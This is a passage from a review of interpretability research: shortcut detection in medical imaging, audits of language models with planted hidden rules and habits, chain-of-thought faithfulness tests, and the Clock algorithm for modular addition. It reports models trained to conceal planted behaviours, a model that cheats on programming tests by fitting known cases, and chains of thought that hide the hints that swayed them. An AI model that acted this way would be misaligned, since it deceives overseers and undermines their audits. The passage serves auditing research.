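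Masking also has problems. Training a new network on images without lungs can show that information is available outside the lungs, but the network trained on full images may not use that information. Researchers can instead test the original network on masked images, as Sourget and colleagues also did, but that network was not trained on images with blacked-out regions and may react to the masking itself. And if the same information is present in many places, hiding one of them changes nothing, even if the network was using it, which is probably why none of the nine squares seemed to matter for race.

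Heat maps are most helpful when they highlight something a person can recognise. In PadChest, Sourget and colleagues found that some maps for an enlarged heart highlighted pacemakers. People with pacemakers often have heart disease, so the cue makes sense, though a pacemaker does not enlarge the heart. In X-rays with the heart region hidden, the maps highlighted the edges of the image, where nobody could see any reason for the prediction. Faint noise from a particular scanner or a failure of the heat-map method could produce this result.

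To get from the part of an image that affects a prediction to the visual attribute responsible, researchers have to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, trained an image generator together with a classifier so that the generator could strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time. They applied it to eye photographs and chest X-rays and had experts interpret the changes. Some of the attributes were known clinical signs, some were confounders, and a few seemed to be new. The method still depends on the generator being able to draw the attribute and on someone recognising what has changed.

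A more basic limitation of hospital data is that nobody knows what the networks use to make their predictions. Training networks on these data has shown that images contain information specialists had overlooked, and researchers can rule out particular explanations once they think of them, but they have no complete list. Gichoya and colleagues tested more explanations than most, yet image settings were found to matter two years later. Hospital data are also poorly suited to testing explanation methods. If a heat map highlights the optic disc, nobody can tell whether the map is right without knowing what the network uses. Researchers can check a heat map only if they put the cue in the images themselves, for instance by adding a hospital tag to the corner of some of the X-rays.

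## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers who plant a shortcut in a model know which shortcut it uses, which nobody knows for a model trained on hospital data. They train the model to rely on a particular cue or rule, confirm that it does, and give it to an investigator who has not been told what the shortcut is. If the investigator's tools work, they should reveal it.

### Tags, stripes and blur

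Early tests of this kind mostly used cues that the investigator already knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran the first careful test with unknown cues. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In one version, the tag appeared only on the hand X-rays of children in the pre-puberty stage.

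Before trying any tool, they checked that each network had learned to use the cue. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the altered class, added the cue, and counted how many predictions switched to that class. The share that switches is the network's spurious score. If adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 out of 200 such X-rays, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

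They then tried three types of explanation. Four feature attribution methods produced heat maps. A concept method called TCAV measured how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, that the investigator illustrates with example pictures. The third type ranked the training pictures by how much each influenced a given prediction.

For the heat maps, three measures compare pairs of maps by visual similarity:

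- Detection of a known cue: how closely the spurious network's map of a tagged picture matches an ideal map that highlights only the tag.
- Cause for concern: how similar the spurious and normal networks' maps are for pictures without the tag. This imitates an investigator who has never heard of the tag. If the maps look alike, nothing in them would raise suspicion.
- False alarms: how similar the two networks' maps are for tagged pictures. If they look alike, the map highlights the tag whether or not the network uses it.

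Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 on detection, and the fourth, guided backpropagation, scored 0.81. For the blur, no method scored above 0.21, although the networks relied on the blur just as heavily.

False alarms were common. Even for normal networks, the similarity between the maps of tagged hand X-rays and the ideal map, which highlights only the tag, was 0.46 to 0.61. Guided backpropagation was best at detecting the tag but also gave the most false alarms. Earlier work had found that its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers, so they may partly show what is conspicuous in the picture.

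The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. Yet the two networks' maps did differ on the hand X-rays, where most of the similarities were between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' scale. A real investigator, though, has no normal network for comparison, and a map of an untagged picture cannot point to the tag.

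When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, the concept method detected the first two but not the blur. When they tested only for anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not tell the spurious networks from the normal ones.

They also showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). One group had received a warning about possible spurious cues and the other had not. The median ratings were:

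| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept method led people to reject the spurious classifiers, and only when they had been given a warning. Among people without a warning, seeing an explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious classifiers from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a one-point difference between medians is not very reliable here. People who got a warning but no explanation rated the spurious classifiers above the normal ones.

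So the tools helped mainly when people already knew what to look for, and then there is a simpler test. Anyone who suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag can paste the tag into a few hundred X-rays and count the predictions that change, which is how the researchers measured that reliance. It is harder to identify a likely shortcut when nobody suspects one yet. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) try to do this for sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*. They isolate the moments that drive a classifier's decisions, have language models describe them, and collect the descriptions that recur, so that a person can check them for possible shortcuts.

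### Hidden rules for buying a car

An investigator can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. This makes tools harder to evaluate, because a tool that reveals a hidden rule adds nothing if asking the model would have revealed it too. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate what a tool adds from what an investigator could learn by asking.

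The researchers made 720 versions of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples. Each version has a hidden rule for answering yes or no to one type of question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every case has ten fields, and every rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on fields the rule doesn't use. The rest learned to answer without a reason.

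The investigator was a language model, GPT-5.1. It received ten random cases with the hidden model's answers, usually along with one tool's output for those cases, and wrote down a guess at the rule behind the answers. A second language model applied the guessed rule to 90 other cases, and the score was the share of the hidden model's answers it predicted correctly.

In one of the car models, the rule was to buy the car if it was used. One of the ten cases was a used white BMW from 2016 with 450 horsepower and a cloth interior, priced at $37,259, and the model answered yes. The tools gave the investigator very different information about this car:

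- The researchers started the model's reply with "yes, because" and let it continue. It added nothing, having learned to give no reasons.
- The logit lens translates the activity at each layer into the words it most favours. By about halfway through the network the top word was "yes", which shows when the answer appears but not where it comes from.
- A sparse autoencoder produced features with labels about legal standards and artistic expression. A version filtered for car-related words did include labels about condition, but also about BMWs and car safety, with no sign of which ones mattered.
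- Relevance patching, or RelP, gave condition the highest importance (7.85), followed by price (6.82) and year (4.80). Colour came last (0.91).

RelP is a form of gradient-based attribution. The ordinary version is easier to write down. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let *e* be the list of numbers that represents one word of the input. The importance of that word is

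‖∂Δ/∂*e*‖

which is how sharply the preference for "yes" responds to a small change in the word's representation. Adding up the words that belong to a field gives the importance of the field. RelP changes the rules for passing this calculation back through the network.

The table gives the percentage of answers that investigators predicted correctly, averaged over all rules. Each figure is uncertain by about two points, but comparisons between tools are somewhat more reliable than this implies, because all the tools were tested on the same models and cases.

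| Information given to the investigator | Models giving no reasons | Models giving true reasons | Models giving false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Cases and the model's own reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Cases and ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Cases and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Cases and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Cases and sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
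| Cases and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models for their reasons worked at least as well as any tool when the stated reasons were true. When the reasons were false or missing, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

Difficulty varied more than the averages suggest. For rules with one field, ten cases alone were enough for 94% accuracy, so a tool could add little. A rule with four fields has 16 possible end points, more than ten cases can cover, and every method scored close to 60% on these rules. Gradients helped more with finding the right fields than with finding the exact thresholds. On models that gave no reasons, the F1 score for naming the fields was 0.78 with RelP and 0.62 with the cases alone.

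Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that doesn't use the model's internals. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that don't fit the ten cases, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It scored between 76% and 79% in the three conditions, about as well as an investigator with ordinary gradients. The program had an advantage, because it considered only decision trees and the rule was one. Still, its scores suggest that GPT-5.1 failed to use some of the information in the ten cases.

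### Why most of the tools did not help

The researchers think this happens because most of the tools detect what the input is about, while gradients track how the model uses it. For example, a used car activates features related to condition whether or not the rule depends on condition.

To test this, they examined the importance that each tool gave to five of the car fields across 80 models. Whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in importance with RelP, 19% with ordinary gradients, and about 2% or less with the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended simply on which field was being scored.

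*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also gives a mixed assessment of sparse autoencoders, which have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple but often fail on data unlike the training data.

Better use of the existing tools may not achieve much more. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent work on improving the investigator for about 25 hours, running 78 experiments. The agent gained 1 to 2 points over RelP but found no new source of information about the rule.

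They also proved a limit on what white-box access can add. Suppose that an ideal investigator already has the known cases, the model's stated reasons and a new case to predict. A tool can improve the prediction only if its output contains further information about the model's answer. If *I* is the amount of that further information, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

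If *I* is zero, the gain is zero, so a tool can add nothing when a model truthfully states its whole rule. When *I* is above zero, the limit on the gain is loose, because it allows a gain of five points with *I* at only 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of a bit.

The limit also applies only to an ideal investigator. A real investigator might benefit from a tool that adds no information but helps them notice a pattern in data they already have. Gradients could have helped partly in this way, but they are closely connected to the rule, so they probably added information too.

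### Investigators who can ask their own questions

The investigators in Pando could not choose their cases, but those in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) could hold whole conversations with the model. The researchers planted 14 habits in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger language model from Meta. Some versions flatter the user, and others invent citations about AI safety or give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. These habits are broader than a rule for a single prediction, but the investigators face much the same problem.

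The researchers made 56 models by combining each habit with two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses at the end, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, investigators succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three most helpful additions all worked through the model's inputs and outputs:

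- continuing a piece of plain text, outside the usual chat format (58.0%);
- writing the user's next message instead of a reply (53.2%);
- continuing a reply whose opening words the investigator had chosen (51.6%).

These techniques helped only when another language model generated a wide range of prompts for them. Investigators who had to write the prompts themselves did no better than with ordinary chat. The second technique was especially good at exposing the favouritism towards Anthropic. When the model being tested wrote the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and investigators then compared how it treated people from different companies. They found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, but rarely found it with chat alone.

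White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned a habit from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by three to four points. Sparse autoencoders clearly helped with only one model, whose habit was scepticism of AI regulation. They raised detection from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the black-box techniques reached 15 in 16.

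A tool could also find the right evidence without leading investigators to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but investigators kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating. Another tool, which pushes the model's activity towards honesty, caused models to generate confessions to faults they did not have. Investigators followed these leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

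Asking a model questions works better for some planted behaviours than for others. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about a patient's sex, age or race in models that answer medical questions. Investigators without white-box tools were better at finding the bias in models that mentioned it more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools helped investigators find the race bias, but one of the tools made them worse at finding the age bias.

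### The method of planting matters

In AuditBench, having the model continue plain text worked best on models that had learned their habit from documents, with success rates above 80%. This makes sense because those models had trained on plain text about the habit. The ranking of tools may therefore depend on how the researchers planted the habit.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. A model organism here is a model with a deliberately planted behaviour, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

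The tools' success still varied widely with the training method, and a method that made one quirk easy to detect often didn't do the same for another. Success also depended on the source of the training data, even when the quirk and training method were the same. Changing only the order of the data had little effect, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain these differences, though the researchers checked this for only one quirk.

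In one training method, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. This is closer to how a quirk might arise naturally, and it often made the quirk harder to detect. They also trained new models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity, led to the correct quirk 16.3% of the time for these new models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly.

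### Are planted shortcuts like natural ones?

There is good evidence that some planted behaviours are unrealistically easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. They ran each one on the first few words of unrelated web pages and subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's. The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. With this information, an investigator identified the general purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best investigator that could only chat with them.

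This trace probably appears because all the training examples share a subject. If they are all about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes in its internal activity all the time. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data greatly reduced the trace, but Szablewski and colleagues found that it did not reliably make the quirks they studied harder to detect.

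Zhong and colleagues argue that if planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that fails on Pando should also fail on natural behaviours. This is reasonable, but planting a behaviour can also make some tools work worse. When Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the Pando car models, they found that fine-tuning had damaged the models' ability to chat and noticeably changed their written reasoning on other problems. They retrained the models with the same rules but less damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that part of the logit lens's poor result in Pando came from how the researchers had trained the models.

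Something similar could be true of the sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had trained on Gemma before anyone planted a rule in it. Their features may represent a shortcut from the model's original training better than one added later. But the sparse autoencoders still gave no clear benefit when Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the fine-tuning data to preserve the original features.

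The objection applies less to the experiment with tags, stripes and blur. Those networks learned the cue together with the task, from a correlation in the training data, which is also how a network would pick up a real hospital tag. The experiment was still unrealistic because a single strong cue was neatly tied to one class. Medical images may contain many weak cues spread across the picture, which heat maps would probably show less clearly than a tag in the corner. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying behaviour that nobody planted, but then they need another way to establish what drives the model's answers.

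## Models' own explanations and tests with edited inputs

People can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which they can't do with an image classifier. Many current models also write a chain of thought, or working text before the answer. Either kind of text would save investigators a lot of work if it were faithful to how the model reached its answer. But a plausible reason can be false, as with the Pando models that had learned to give reasons based on the wrong fields. Researchers therefore need a way to check a model's explanations without already knowing how the model works.

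### Planting a hint

The usual check on models' explanations goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added hints to prompts to favour a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried this on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

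Young extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the plain question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases, have another language model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

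The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times across five types of hint. Young used two methods to measure whether they acknowledged the hint. One used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The other searched for keywords, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged (Sonnet judge) | Acknowledged (keywords, then panel) |
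|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in tags marked as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the Sonnet judge's count, individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and model size made little difference. The two results for the professor hint probably differ so much because the models nearly always mention the professor but often don't give the professor's opinion as their reason.

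These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the two tests. The rates also depend on which text people can see. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

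In ordinary use, a cue may be buried in an email that the model looks up. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models cues about a user's preferences, such as the user's politics. The cue was either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it. For each answer that matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, the chain of thought recorded such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference.

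Part of this gap may come from coincidence. Some answers would have matched the preference anyway, so in those cases there was no decision to record. Such matches are probably a larger share of the total when the cue has less effect. Answers matched the preference 58% of the time when the user's message stated it, and 43% when the model had to infer it from a tool's output.

### What an omission means

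It is also debatable whether a chain of thought that leaves out the hint is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this might happen, in which the hint slightly biases the reasoning and the effect builds up, mostly without being mentioned. Each written step could then really lead to the next, and the text would omit only why the steps lean in one direction. This seems a fair defence of the individual steps, but a reader would still not expect the answer to change when the hint was removed, and readers often need to know whether it would.

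A more practical objection is that the test works only on models that fall for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that this weakness becomes less common as models improve, which leaves fewer cases to examine. No standard replacement exists yet. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and the results that Anthropic and OpenAI do report come from different methods.

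### Predicting what an edit will do

Mayne and colleagues propose a more general test: a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. They show another language model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer. The predictor has to guess the first model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, then

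gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most of the questions came from real records, and the two records in a pair differed in one or two features. Averaged over five predictors, the gain was between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped somewhat. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

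An explanation can produce a positive gain even if the model did not examine its own reasoning to write it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain was then 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. They interpret this difference, which appeared in all five model families, as evidence of self-knowledge. But the replacement explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of an explanation's value here seems to come from stating a sensible reason for the answer, which another capable model can also do.

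### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

Records with a few named fields are much tidier than most of what people ask language models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and works out what triggers it. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot users, 30 times each.
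2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes. It runs 5 to 15 such experiments, some of them to test rival explanations.
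4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations that score well.

This is much like what Pfungst did with Hans, but a complete investigation costs one or two dollars and the system can run thousands.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short animation program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the rounding step gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

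The agent tried other names as well:

| Parameter names | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

Gemma also made the error when the agent showed it the function without the rest of the program (93%), and even when the agent added a comment that described what the two parameters really did (73%). Gemma evidently interpreted the names as the limits of the output, mainly when both names suggested a limit.

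CHIVE can also expose an unfaithful chain of thought without a planted hint. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

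### Tools that read internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether white-box tools help people predict a model's behaviour. They turned each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and as false only if it changed it by at most 15. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

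The predictor was a language model that read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity at a single word in ordinary prose. The table gives the AUC for three predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
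|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for claims about Qwen3-8B and when the predictor could use the tools more often. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting each tool's instructions and settings, without success.

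The tools did change the predictor's answers. In one case, Gemma looked up the goals of a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. In other cases the descriptions helped, for example by revealing that Gemma had memorised an association. Overall, the natural-language autoencoder made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit wouldn't matter. This lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

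The tools' outputs nearly always covered both what the agent had edited and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that had changed the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only three. Most of the tools in the Pando study had the same weakness. The researchers suggest that internal activity may not contain the causal relationship at all, in which case a tool would have to examine the weights or trace circuits. It is also possible that the relationship is there but current tools fail to reveal it, or that the predictor needs better instructions for using them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

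The researchers also excluded any tool that intervenes, because editing the prompt would run the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess, and changing the model's internal values would come close to doing so. This makes sense for a prediction test, but it rules out the methods best suited to finding causes. The study also didn't test gradient-based attribution, the one type of tool that helped on Pando, so its negative result applies to tools that describe activity and not to white-box access in general. The highest possible score is also unknown, since the effects of some edits may be unpredictable without trying them.

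Similar tools have helped investigators find planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this success to the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. For example, if a model was trained to guard a secret word, an investigator can list the concepts that are active as the reply begins and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a model's behaviour is usually something visible in the prompt, such as a parameter name, but it is hard to tell which of the many visible details matters.

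Defenders of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for people to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, both models named the reported cause within their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that a plausible hypothesis is often easy to find without looking inside the model.

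### Training models to predict themselves

Researchers can also use the results of experiments with edited inputs as correct answers when training models to predict their own behavior. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change its answer to a question, and what the new answer would be. It got both parts right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, got both right 58.1% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outsider does not have.

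Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the model may learn to describe an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the explanations can follow the new behaviour instead. They trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour. Some changes happened anyway, and where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

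Much of this success may be specific to hints. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded chains of thought that let another model predict the answer to an edited question. When the edit removed a hint, the score for detecting the hint's influence rose by 35 points. With more varied edits, predictions improved by only 2 points. The training also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for it.

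Karvonen and colleagues got broader improvements by training on CHIVE's claims, which cover many kinds of behaviour. Their models improved on new conversations, on transcripts from an automated safety-testing tool, and on hints, which the training did not target. In one test, the user stated an opinion and Qwen3-8B had to judge whether it would have answered differently without it. Before training, the model answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B still answered yes too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

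Training on full written explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific and confidently worded but often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged access. On new conversations, their trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the transcript. Llama learned to predict Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' result, which came from almost the same pair of models. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may appear on varied behaviour only after much more training. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another negative result, in which models predicted their own temperature (the setting that controls how random their outputs are) no better than they predicted that of other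 models.

### Correct predictions without the internal steps

A model could pass all these tests without anyone knowing its internal steps. For example, the explanation that parameter names mislead Gemma correctly predicts what happens when someone renames the parameters, but it does not identify which parts of the network respond to the names or how that response overrides the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues say they use "explanation" only for claims about behaviour.

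Guo and colleagues got closer to the mechanism by copying internal activity from one run of their model into another. Changes that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The answer and the explanation therefore seem to depend on much of the same activity, but the test does not show what the model computes with it.

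An explanation can predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about the steps. Claude, for example, said it added two numbers by carrying the one, but its network used a different method. Both methods give the same sums, so testing the explanation with different numbers would not reveal the mistake.

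## Small networks whose whole computation has been worked out

To find out which method a network uses to compute a sum, researchers have to work through its internal steps. They have done this most thoroughly for very small networks that learned one kind of arithmetic. These networks are the clearest examples of mechanistic understanding so far, but researchers have still revised their explanations of them several times.

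### Clock arithmetic and grokking

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 is 2, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. It has one attention layer, which combines information from different places in the input, followed by one layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The network receives every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested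 it on the rest.

The network soon answered every training question correctly but still did badly on the test questions, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. There was no delay when the network had enough training data, and the jump never came without weight decay or a similar constraint. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which favours solutions that work with small weights.

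### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues later named this the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). On a twelve-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Adding them gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

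A network cannot simply add the angles, because it stores each position on the circle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. It has to compute the coordinates of the combined angle from those of *a* and *b*. If *w* is the angle for one step from a number to the next, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Look up cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:
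   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. Give every possible answer *c* the score
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)
4. Do the same for several values of *w*, add up the scores, and output the answer with the highest total.

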